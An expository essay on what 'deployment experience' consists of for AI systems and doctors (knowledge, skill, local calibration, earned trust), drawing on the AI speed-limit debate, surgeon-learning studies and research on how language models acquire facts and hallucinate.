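# What deployment experience consists of: knowledge, skill, local calibration and earned trust, and which of them AI pretraining can supply

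## The dispute over deployment experience and AI's speed limits

Deployment experience is whatever a system, its developer or the people around it gain from using the system on real cases with real consequences. A newly qualified doctor and an AI system starting at the same hospital both have too little of it, in different ways. The doctor has passed her examinations and spent time on wards under supervision, but she does not know that this hospital's laboratory stops running one of the blood tests at six in the evening. She has put in only a few chest drains and is slow at it. She knows from textbooks roughly how likely a heart attack is when a patient has chest pain, but this department's patients may be older or sicker than those the textbooks describe. A senior colleague will check her decisions for some months because nobody there has seen her work.

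Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read patients' records and recommend tests and treatments. The system was trained on far more medical text than any doctor reads in a lifetime, though probably on nothing about the hospital laboratory's hours. It can describe how to put in a chest drain but has never done it, which may not matter, since it doesn't perform procedures. A more serious question is whether it can manage an investigation that lasts several days, with results arriving late and out of order. Its estimate of how common heart attacks are depends on its training data, which may not match the hospital's patients. The hospital also has no record of how the system's recommendations turn out.

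People would say that both newcomers lack experience. In much of the argument over how fast AI can spread through medicine, driving and law, people also use the word without distinguishing between kinds of experience.

### The speed-limit argument and the reply

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but only after decades. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. In their account, systems in consequential fields improve through a loop. People use a system, its use reveals failures and produces new data, developers redesign it, and the better version is put to more realistic use, which exposes new problems. If this loop cannot run fast, it sets a speed limit, meaning a minimum time for AI to reach wide, consequential use, however fast AI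 methods improve.

Their main illustration contrasts chess with driving. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess from the rules, with no human games to study. It began with random moves and played both sides of every game, searching through 800 simulated lines of play before each move. When a game ended, the rules determined the result. The training procedure then adjusted the program to predict results more accurately and to choose moves closer to those the search had favoured, and the adjusted program played the next games. After four hours of training, it outperformed Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. Training took nine hours in total, and the finished program lost none of its 100 match games against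 Stockfish.

Self-driving cars developed through a similar loop over more than two decades. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produced better data, and the data improved the technology. But developers could not speed this up by putting a thousand times as many half-ready cars on the road, because the cars' mistakes would have hurt people, so safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

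AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in its nine hours of training, about 1,360 a second, on 5,000 specialised chips. It learned very little from each game compared with a human player. It was fast because each game took few resources to play, the result was certain as soon as the game ended, and losing harmed nobody. Driving differs from chess in all three ways, so the comparison alone cannot show which difference explains why driving took carmakers decades.

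Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument beyond dangerous work. Organisations hold a lot of unwritten knowledge, so the loop may have to run separately in each sector and sometimes in each organisation, and privacy rules may keep one hospital's lessons from another. Their medical example is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan told a World Bank audience that learning from the internet "is over" and that AI now "needs to learn by doing."

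The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that decade-long loops follow only if AI stays as inefficient at learning from data as it is now, or at least never becomes more efficient than people, and it sees no justification for assuming that. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel.

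Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the reply mostly does not address their argument. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing fast, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system and no improvement to its design would remove them. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked about a model that trains mostly on games, code and simulations and then carries its abilities over to messier tasks such as booking travel. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer of this kind, or truly convincing simulation, would be evidence against the speed limit. He also asked her to distinguish how hard the data are to collect from how serious the consequences of an error are.

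### How models learn, and when they stop

The AI systems in this dispute are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model is a network of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a snapshot of the current weights captures what the model has learned so far.

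In broad pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict very large, general collections of text and other data before fitting it to any job. In the simplest version, the model sees the opening of a passage, such as a published case report, and assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. To predict the end of case reports well, a model has to learn a good deal about which symptoms go with which diseases, even though nobody set out to teach it medicine.

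Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. (AlphaZero learned this way with no pretraining.) The method works best where a machine can do the scoring. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and in much of medicine success is both.

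A model can also use information it wasn't trained on. The user or the hospital's software can put information such as the laboratory's timetable or a patient's notes into the prompt, which is the text the model receives along with a request. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. In early 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and two million tokens is about 25 novels. Software can also search a database and add the relevant passages to the prompt, which is called retrieval. None of this changes the model's weights, so the same facts must be supplied again next time.

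Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it. If a doctor corrects the model one day, the correction won't carry over to the next unless the software stores it and supplies it again. Transformer gives two reasons for the practice. New training tends to overwrite what a model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every user's feedback. Developers can add a small set of trainable weights on top of the frozen ones, which works for modest changes, or they can gather records of use and train a new version.

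*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes the ordinary language model as "trained once and frozen", but exceptions are starting to appear. The paper reports an early experiment in which researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers and the means to run itself. The model edited its weights and became 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had never seen.

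The definition of deployment experience doesn't specify who gains it, because a model with fixed weights is the same after ten thousand patients as it was before the first. If anyone has gained from those cases, it is the staff who have learned when to overrule the model, the hospital that kept the logs, or the developer who will train the next version on them.

### What models can do in late 2026

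The chatbots of 2023 are a poor guide to the systems now in question. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates a task by how long a human expert needs for it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Between two Claude models released two and a half months apart, the horizon on software tasks rose from about five hours to about twelve, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports; in January she had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year. By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR's own account of the update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that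 these abilities are getting harder to measure. Work that calls for judgement has gone less well: when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The research group Epoch AI tried models on jobs its own employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to gather context and use tools. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found in October. A month later their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

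An average like 65% does not show what was missing. A model might fail at such a job because it lacked some fact about how Epoch works, or because it had all the facts but handled the job badly. If more deployment helped at all, it would help with these failures in different ways.

### Four things that go by the name of experience

The laboratory's closing time is declarative knowledge, meaning facts that people can state and pass on in words. Putting in a chest drain takes procedural skill, the ability to carry out a task well, which is shown by doing it. Judging chest pain in this department calls for local calibration, meaning that the probabilities a doctor or a system gives match the frequencies observed at that site. With good local calibration, about one in five patients given a 20% chance of a heart attack turn out to have had one. The senior colleague who checks the new doctor's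 decisions is looking for grounds for earned trust, which is reliance that the available evidence justifies. That evidence includes a track record, a recorded history of outcomes on real cases that is open to those who must decide whether to rely on the doctor or the system.

The division matters because each kind of experience comes from a different source and at a different pace. Someone can tell the doctor about the laboratory in ten seconds, or add a line to the AI system's prompt about as quickly, if someone has noticed that the fact needs stating. Skill comes from practice with feedback. That practice can take very little time when a computer can stage and score it, as with AlphaZero, but how far clinical work allows this is an open question.

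Local calibration needs outcomes from the site itself. If a hospital already has good records of past patients, calibration may take an afternoon. Otherwise, the hospital has to wait for new patients, and a department that sees three heart attacks a week will need about two years to record three hundred, however capable the AI system is.

Building a track record also takes cases, but the system doesn't have to learn anything from them. A model can treat ten thousand patients well with its weights unchanged, and that still gives the hospital a good reason to rely on it. The AI Futures Project's example of a teenager who drives passably after twenty hours of practice is therefore evidence about procedural skill. A regulator who wants to know how often a particular self-driving system crashes would still need data from enough miles to estimate the rate.

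## Four kinds of experience and how to tell them apart

In ordinary work, people gain the four kinds of experience together. As a new doctor treats her first hundred patients with chest pain, she learns facts about the hospital, gets quicker, corrects her estimate of how often chest pain there means a heart attack, and builds a record that her seniors can check. Telling the kinds apart requires changing one, at least in imagination, while keeping the others the same.

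### A test for each kind

Words can convey declarative knowledge, so a memo can be used to test for it. Someone writes down what an experienced worker knows and gives it to a newcomer who is otherwise competent. If the newcomer then does the job equally well, she lacked only declarative knowledge. A memo is enough to teach her when the laboratory closes, but not how to put in a chest drain, because she will still be slow and clumsy the first time even if she has memorised every step. Knowledge counts as declarative if someone could state it, even if nobody has. Every ward relies partly on facts that nobody has written down because everyone there already knows them.

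Procedural skill improves with practice even when the information stays fixed. AlphaZero, the chess program, is an especially clear case. It had the rules from the start, so what it gained from its games was skill. Human practice also teaches facts. A trainee who discovers that one brand of chest drain tends to kink has learned something she could put in a memo. To measure her gain in skill, one would have to give that memo to someone who hadn't practised and see how much better the trainee still performed. Philosophers dispute whether knowing how to do something is a form of knowing facts, but the test works either way.

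The test for local calibration is to move the system to a new site. Its probabilities may no longer match the observed frequencies there, while its discrimination (how well it ranks riskier cases above safer ones) stays the same. Suppose a system gives 200 patients with chest pain a 30% chance of a heart attack and another 800 a 5% chance. At the hospital where its developers fitted it, 60 of the 200 and 40 of the 800 have had one, so the probabilities are right. At the new hospital, the numbers are 30 and 20. Patients in the high-risk group are still six times as likely to have had a heart attack as the rest, but every probability is now twice what it should be. Halving them all would correct the system, with no new medical knowledge required.

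The trouble in this example comes from the base rate, the share of cases at a site in which the outcome occurs. It is 10% at the old hospital and 5% at the new one. Local calibration is partly declarative knowledge about a place, because someone who has counted the outcomes can put the base rate in a memo. But nobody can write the memo until the site has outcomes to count, and the figure goes out of date when the patients change. A doctor who has read it may also fail to adjust her own judgements by the right amount.

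A track record is evidence that other people have about a person, so it can be lost without any change in that person. Suppose a fire burns every record of a surgeon's operations. Her skill and judgement are unchanged, and so are her next patient's chances, but a hospital thinking of hiring her has much less to go on. If someone then finds a second set of the files, the hospital regains its grounds for relying on her, though she still hasn't changed.

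People can also be more skilled than their records show. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of “Truly Autonomous” Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led Cardiac Surgery* covers 803 heart operations led by senior residents, who are surgeons near the end of their training. Their patients did about as well as similar patients whose operations were led by consultants. The residents had no long history of independent work, but their teachers had evidence of their skill from watching them take on more and more of each operation.

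### Who holds each kind

A doctor carries her own knowledge, skill and judgement, but an AI system's are spread among several holders, and the hospital controls only some of them.

| | Model | Developer | Users | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative knowledge | Facts from training; facts in the prompt, while they stay there | Failure reports from many customers | Which of the system's answers to doubt | Local rules, databases and logs |
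| Procedural skill | Abilities stored in the weights | Methods for training and testing models | Skill at supervising the system | Routines for dividing work between staff and system |
| Local calibration | Weights, or a correction to the output | Outcomes from other sites | A sense of how often the system is right here | Records of local outcomes |
| Track record | Nothing | Outcomes and incidents across customers | Memories of past cases | Logs that match recommendations with outcomes |

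The last row has no entry for the model because the people who decide whether to rely on a system must be able to inspect its record. A model's own report that it has done well can't replace that record, and neither can a surgeon's. Users' memories are only slightly better, since a nurse who has watched a system for a year may have good reasons to trust it that she can't show to anyone else.

The feedback loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe passes through most of these holders, and any of them can delay or stop it. If a hospital's lawyers won't release the logs, a model can't learn from them, even if it could do so in an hour.

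### A copied surgeon, a new model and a move

If a machine copied an expert heart surgeon exactly, memories included, and the copy started work at the same hospital, she would know when the laboratory closes. She would operate as well as the original and judge risks as accurately. But she would never have operated on anyone, so there would be no record of her results.

Whether the hospital should rely on her depends on what it knows about the machine. If earlier copies have been accurate, the original surgeon's record is excellent evidence of how she will perform, and the hospital's trust in her is earned even though she has no record of her own. If the hospital thinks she is a stranger, it has no such grounds for trust, even though she may be highly skilled. Earned trust can therefore rest on someone else's track record, as long as there is good evidence that the two people are alike.

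This situation is routine with AI. A hospital that starts a second copy of a model on another computer gets identical weights. If the prompts and software are also the same, the hospital has no reason to make the new copy earn trust from scratch, because the track record belongs to that version of the model in that set-up.

Now suppose the supplier replaces the model with a better version. The new model still gets the local facts, because the hospital's software puts them in the prompt. It is more skilled on average, though it may be worse at some task the old one did well. Local calibration may not carry over. Say the staff call a cardiologist whenever the model puts the risk of a heart attack above 15%. The new model may rank patients better but give higher figures for all of them, and staff following the same rule would then call the cardiologist far more often. If the hospital has kept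 old cases with their outcomes, it can run the new model on them and correct this quickly.

The track record loses the most value because it describes a model that the hospital no longer uses. How useful it remains depends on how similar the two versions are and whether the supplier's earlier upgrades improved performance on real cases. The staff's experience also becomes less reliable. A nurse who had learned that the old model overrated the risk in young patients may keep discounting the new model's warnings after the fault has been fixed.

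An expert who moves to another hospital takes her skill and general knowledge with her, but many of the local facts she knew no longer apply. A colleague could tell her most of the new ones in the first week. Her estimates of risk will fit her old patients until she has seen enough new ones. Her files still describe her, unlike the replaced model's, but they record results that also depended on her old team.

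### What surgeons carry between hospitals

Many heart surgeons work at more than one hospital, so researchers can compare the same surgeon in different surroundings. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) used state records of coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon grafts a blood vessel to carry blood around a blockage. The records covered more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals, while the anaesthetists, nurses and technicians usually worked at only one.

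Huckman and Pisano estimated each patient's chance of dying in hospital, allowing for how ill the patient had been beforehand. They counted the surgeon's operations in the previous quarter, separating those at the same hospital from those elsewhere. When a surgeon had done about 18 more operations at the same hospital, the death rate was a third of a percentage point lower, compared with an average predicted rate of 1.8%. Ten more operations elsewhere were associated with a rate about a hundredth of a point lower, which was not statistically significant. One surgeon, whom they chose as a stark example, had a risk-adjusted death rate of 0.7% over 143 operations at one hospital and 3.6% over 74 at another, though these rates are based on about one death at the first hospital and five at the second.

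The finding is weaker than it may sound, because the estimate for operations elsewhere is imprecise. Taken alone, that estimate is compatible with a benefit nearly as large as the local one. The direct comparison is better evidence. If practice helped equally wherever it took place, a gap this wide would turn up only about 3 times in 100. Huckman and Pisano calculated that moving all of these travelling surgeons' patients to each surgeon's main hospital would have prevented only about 12 of the roughly 600 deaths a year. They acknowledge that their data can't show whether surgeons and teams learned to work together or suited each other from the start.

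Causation may also run the other way. The Incidental Economist's *Does practice make perfect?*, a health economics blog post, explains that doctors refer patients to hospitals with good results, so a low death rate can lead to more operations. Huckman and Pisano reduced this problem by using the previous quarter's operations and adjusting for each surgeon's and each hospital's overall death rate. They did not adjust for each surgeon's past results at each hospital. If local doctors noticed that a surgeon got better results at one of her hospitals and sent more patients to her there, the figures would look much the same even if she learned nothing.

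Ramanarayanan (2006), in *Does Practice make Perfect?*, used surgeons' departures as a natural experiment. When a heart surgeon retires, the remaining colleagues take over the patients, so their workload rises for a reason unrelated to their skill. In Florida's bypass operations from 1994 to 2003, each extra operation gained this way lowered the death rate among a surgeon's patients by 0.03 percentage points, a relative drop of nearly 1%. The benefit was the same at every hospital where the surgeon worked. On this evidence, surgeons take everything they gain from practice with them from one hospital to another.

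The Florida design gives better evidence that practice causes improvement, provided that surgeons don't leave for reasons that also affect their colleagues' results. But it measures only the effect of more operations on surgeons who are already established at a hospital and take on a colleague's patients. They probably already know the staff and equipment, so further practice would mainly improve their technique, which they can use anywhere. The Pennsylvania data also include surgeons who operated only occasionally at a second hospital, where getting to know the place might matter most. Both results could be right if surgeons become familiar with a hospital in their first few dozen operations and keep improving their technique for years, though neither study tests that explanation.

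Other work suggests that how well a surgeon's experience carries over between hospitals depends on which operations the surgeon has practised. *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* follows 71 surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new heart operation was introduced. Experience with the new operation was more specific to one hospital than experience with related operations.

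Moving can also change which patients a surgeon gets. *Learning by Doing and Endogenous Patient-Physician Matching*, which draws on 121,801 bypass operations in New York State, points out that a surgeon may be senior at one hospital and junior at another. If her results change suddenly, the cause is then more likely to be the patients the hospital assigns her than a sudden change in her skill. When an expert moves, some of what looks like lost experience may therefore be the effect of different cases.

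Some learning seems to belong to a whole unit. Maharaj (2025), in *Does experience matter?*, studied 273,001 patients with sepsis in 231 intensive care units in the UK. Ambulances usually take such patients to the nearest unit, so the tendency of better units to attract more patients is less of a problem here than in surgery. Survival was more strongly linked to the number of sepsis patients a unit had treated in earlier quarters than to the number it was treating at the time, which points to learning rather than the advantages of size. Maharaj counted each unit's patients, not each doctor's, so the learning could lie in the staff or in the unit's routines.

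Whether the hospital or the surgeon matters more depends on the operation. In weight-loss surgery, *Variation in outcomes after metabolic bariatric surgery* attributes most of the explained differences in outcome to hospitals and much less to surgeons. For emergency repair of a torn aorta, however, *Determinants of outcomes following surgery for type A acute aortic dissection* reports that patients were less likely to die if their surgeon did more of these operations, while the number done at the hospital made no significant difference.

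### Working relationships and authority

Huckman and Pisano suggest two reasons why surgeons might do better at the hospital where they operate most. They may know the people and equipment there, or they may have influence, since a hospital might give its best anaesthetists and nurses to a surgeon who brings in many patients. Neither reason fits neatly into the four kinds of experience.

To separate influence from familiarity, Huckman and Pisano used a surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a rough measure of influence. Controlling for this share reduced the estimated benefit of local practice by about a fifth. It also made the gap between local and outside practice less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 13 times in 100. Influence may therefore explain part of the local benefit. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman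 and Pisano, 2006), the published version of the study, describes its evidence for familiarity as preliminary.

Later work makes a stronger case for familiarity. Chen (2020), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, studied patients having bypass surgery or a procedure that widens a blocked artery with a small balloon. Chen used records from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, to count how often the doctor performing the procedure had worked with the doctors who looked after the patient before and after it. The study compared emergency patients of the same surgeon or heart specialist, because in an emergency patients and doctors have little chance to choose each other. An increase of one standard deviation in shared experience cut deaths within 30 days by 10% for the balloon procedure and 12% for bypass surgery. Patients also needed fewer medical resources.

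A doctor's own experience was a poor substitute for shared experience. For the balloon procedure, Chen estimated that the doctor would need to be four standard deviations more experienced than average before shared experience stopped making a difference.

Some of what these doctors gained was knowledge that could be written in a memo. Physicians told Chen that they came to know which drugs and stents a colleague preferred and when to let the patient out of bed. The doctors also gained trust. Surgeons said that physicians who knew them reported complications promptly instead of leaving them to find out days later. Some of the gain was probably joint skill, the kind that lets a practised surgical team work with very little talk. These kinds of experience are all already on the list, but here two or more people hold them together.

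It seems simpler to treat a team as one more holder of skill and knowledge than to add a fifth kind of experience. One could argue for a fifth kind because examining each doctor alone might never reveal how well they work as a pair, but the same is true of an organisation's routines. In practice, copying one member of a team doesn't copy the relationship unless the others accept the copy as the same colleague. Replacing a model has a similar drawback, even if the new one is better, because the doctors who worked with the old one have to learn the new one's habits.

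Authority is separate from experience, although people often gain it because they have experience. A hospital could give a surgeon first choice of anaesthetist on her first morning, or let an AI system order blood tests as soon as it is installed, without either having learned anything. Differences in authority can also distort comparisons. If a hospital lets its old system order tests directly but makes a new one wait for a doctor's signature, the old system may get better results even when the two are equally good.

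### Doctors with more years in practice

Experience does not seem to be a single thing that grows with time, because doctors with more years in practice do not generally give better care. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of this. Doctors with more years in practice performed worse on every measure in 32 of them, and on some measures in another 13. Only two evaluations found that performance simply improved with years, one of them on only some measures.

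Most of these evaluations tested something closer to declarative knowledge than to skill. Twelve measured what doctors knew, and all twelve found that longer-serving doctors knew less. Another 43 measured whether doctors followed current standards for diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Only seven measured what happened to patients. In one survey about heart attacks, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which treatments save lives and less likely to believe in treatments that research had discredited. The older doctors may have remembered what they were correctly taught but missed later changes to it.

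Outdated knowledge can still harm patients. The outcome study that Choudhry and colleagues judged strongest of the seven covered 39,007 patients hospitalised with heart attacks. Mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had left medical school, even after the researchers adjusted for how many such patients the doctor treated. This adjustment separates the passage of time from the amount of practice. Years in practice combine the two, since they reflect a doctor's age, date of training and number of cases seen, among other things.

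Ajmi and Aase (2021), in *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, updated the review with research published from June 2004 to November 2020. Of 63 evaluations, 27 linked experience to better care on at least some measures, 22 found no link and 14 linked it to worse care. Ajmi and Aase counted a doctor's caseload as experience, as well as age and years in practice, and they looked at a wider range of outcomes, so their results don't show that older doctors had improved since 2005.

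One study in their review, covering 356 heart specialists and more than 145,000 procedures, shows why it matters how experience is measured. Specialists who had done more procedures had lower death rates, but years since medical school made no difference. The review's most consistent results were for safety. Six of eleven evaluations favoured experienced doctors, four of them concerning surgical patients, and none favoured inexperienced doctors. In childbirth, complication rates fell fastest over a doctor's first decade of practice and much more slowly in the third.

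The most recent review, *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026), weakly supports the same conclusion. It covered 17 studies with more than seven million patients. Older surgeons generally had lower patient mortality, while in non-surgical care there was some evidence of lower mortality among younger doctors' patients. This is roughly what one would expect if manual practice matters more in surgery and up-to-date knowledge matters more in prescribing. But only three of the studies concerned non-surgical care, and Heybati and colleagues rated seven of the 17 as having a severe or critical risk of bias. Weak surgeons may also stop operating early, which would make older surgeons look better as a group even if none of them had improved.

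### Tacit knowledge

Choudhry and colleagues contrast explicit knowledge, which goes out of date, with the tacit knowledge and skills that people expect doctors to build up over the years. The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully put into words. The term is awkward here because it includes both knowledge and skill, and part of what it covers belongs under calibration.

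An experienced emergency nurse glances at a patient and says that something is wrong. She may have noticed that the patient is sitting in a position that often goes with a certain illness. If she can work this out when asked, it was declarative knowledge that nobody had stated. She may instead be using a skill, such as a trained eye for small changes in skin colour, which a beginner couldn't get from a description. Or she may have a sense, from thousands of patients at this hospital, of how often people who look like this turn out to be seriously ill, which is partly local calibration.

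The tests can separate knowledge, skill and calibration, at least roughly. An interviewer records everything the experienced nurse can explain and gives it to a competent newcomer. Whatever the newcomer can now do as a result depended on declarative knowledge. If she closes the remaining gap by practising on recorded cases, without learning new facts, she had lacked skill. If she can already pick out the sickest patients but overestimates how many of them will need intensive care, she lacks calibration.

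This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly partly because organisations hold a great deal of unwritten knowledge. Knowledge may be unwritten because nobody could write it, or because nobody has needed to. The only way to find out is to try writing it down, and the result depends partly on who will read it. A full account of how a ward handles its unusual cases might run to thousands of pages, too many for a new nurse to read. A model with a two-million-token context window could read it all before seeing a patient, but somebody would still have to write it, and reading it might not make the model good at the work.

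## Declarative knowledge: facts that text contains and facts it lacks

A language model deployed at a hospital already has a large stock of medical facts, which it acquired by predicting words during pretraining. For example, many training passages describe doctors using protamine to reverse heparin, a drug that thins the blood. After enough of these passages have shifted its weights in the same direction, the model gives "protamine" a high probability wherever the context calls for it, including after a doctor asks what reverses heparin.

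A single passage has little effect on what a model knows. Researchers have inserted made-up facts into a model's pretraining text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. According to *Facts in Stats* (2025), each appearance of a fact raised its probability a little, and the gain faded unless the fact appeared again.

### Frequency and wording

How well a model recalls a fact therefore depends on how often the fact appears. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the paper presents evidence that the documents caused the improvement. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the models of 2022 would have had to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions that few documents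 cover.

Each further repetition of a fact improves a model's recall of it by less. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports an experiment with small models, of 360 million weights, trained on text that included fictional facts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over a fact's first 300 appearances and levelled off at around 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar pattern for real facts in OLMo, a model with public training data, where the chance of correct recall rose with the logarithm of a fact's frequency.

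Varied wording also helps a model use the facts it has read. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models learned about invented people from short biographies, then practised answering questions about some of them. They correctly answered 9.7% of questions about the other people when each biography had appeared in only one version, and over 96.6% when each had appeared in five versions with different wording and sentence order. A model that has seen a fact in one fixed passage may learn to continue the passage without being able to use the fact anywhere else. Mixing questions and answers into the pretraining text raised accuracy above 85% even with one version of each biography.

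Paraphrasing doesn't always help. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same text improved performance for only about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. Paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion weights, and the benefit shrank when training used more text for each weight update.

Many documents describe the use of protamine, in varied wording, but a hospital's rule about blood samples might appear in only one document on its public website. A model could have been trained on that document and still be unable to state the rule.

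### A lower limit on errors about arbitrary facts

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a theorem about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Informally, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

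The exact version is slightly different. Suppose the training text consists of N samples, each of which pairs a question with its answer or with "I don't know". Let s be the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. Let m be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

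Here δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit its training text. For the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, δ is the difference between the set's share of the training text and its share of the model's output. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better simply by scaling those answers' probabilities up or down. A model calibrated to its training text in this way can still misjudge the risks of a particular hospital's patients.

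Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 20 million are about people who appear only once, so s is 20%. The other 80 million are about 2 million better-known people who appear 40 times each. The term 2/m takes off about half a percentage point, and the term with the logarithm takes off 1.5 points. If δ is zero, the model must get at least 18.0% of birthdays wrong. People who appear only once account for 20% of the statements but 91% of the people (20 million of 22 million). Using the share of statements makes sense because the theorem assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them.

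The unavoidable errors mostly concern people who never appear in the training text, rather than those who appear once. Alan Turing devised a way to use the count of single appearances to estimate how often a question will concern someone new. If a fifth of the statements so far were somebody's only appearance, then about a fifth of future ones will concern somebody new. The model has no information about these people's birthdays, but it has learned that writers state birthdays without hedging, so it does the same and is almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model could keep its error rate in this example to about 20.1%, so the lower limit is close to the best that a calibrated model can do. Real models often fail to retain facts they have seen only once, which would raise their error rates.

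The theorem is useful only for large bodies of text. With a million statements in the same proportions, the lower limit drops to 7.7%, and with ten thousand it falls below zero, so it rules out no error rate. The theorem also assumes that the text contains no errors and words each fact in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher where those assumptions fail.

A more important condition is that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Much of medicine isn't like this. Protamine carries a positive charge and heparin a negative one, so a chemist who had never read about the treatment might guess that they bind. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier version of the argument, contrasts arbitrary facts with facts that can be worked out systematically. Many local facts fall somewhere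 in between. A laboratory's closing time, for example, is partly predictable, because most laboratories that close do so in the evening. *Innovation* (2026) discusses a weaker form of the earlier theorem's condition, in which some unseen statements may be more likely to be true than others, up to a fixed factor.

The theorem applies to models that have only been pretrained. Developers can then train a model to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues note that a simple database would never hallucinate if it answered the questions it contains and returned "I don't know" to all others. They say models keep guessing largely because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model gains by guessing even when it has a 10% chance of being right. They propose telling the model in advance how many points it will lose for a wrong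 answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, because at 80% confidence it would lose a point on average.

### Recall and guessing in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures both knowledge and guessing with its AA-Omniscience test. The test has 3,000 private questions with open answers, in fields such as law, health, business and software, and models must answer from their weights, without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Around the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The firm had just removed questions that were too easy to separate the models (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the 68% is weak evidence of how many of the facts used in ordinary work a model knows.

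The firm's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and refusals, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. The table uses scores from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the results page to show what the rates mean for three models.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
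|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets about seven more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about twelve more wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how easily staff can look up an answer the model doesn't give.

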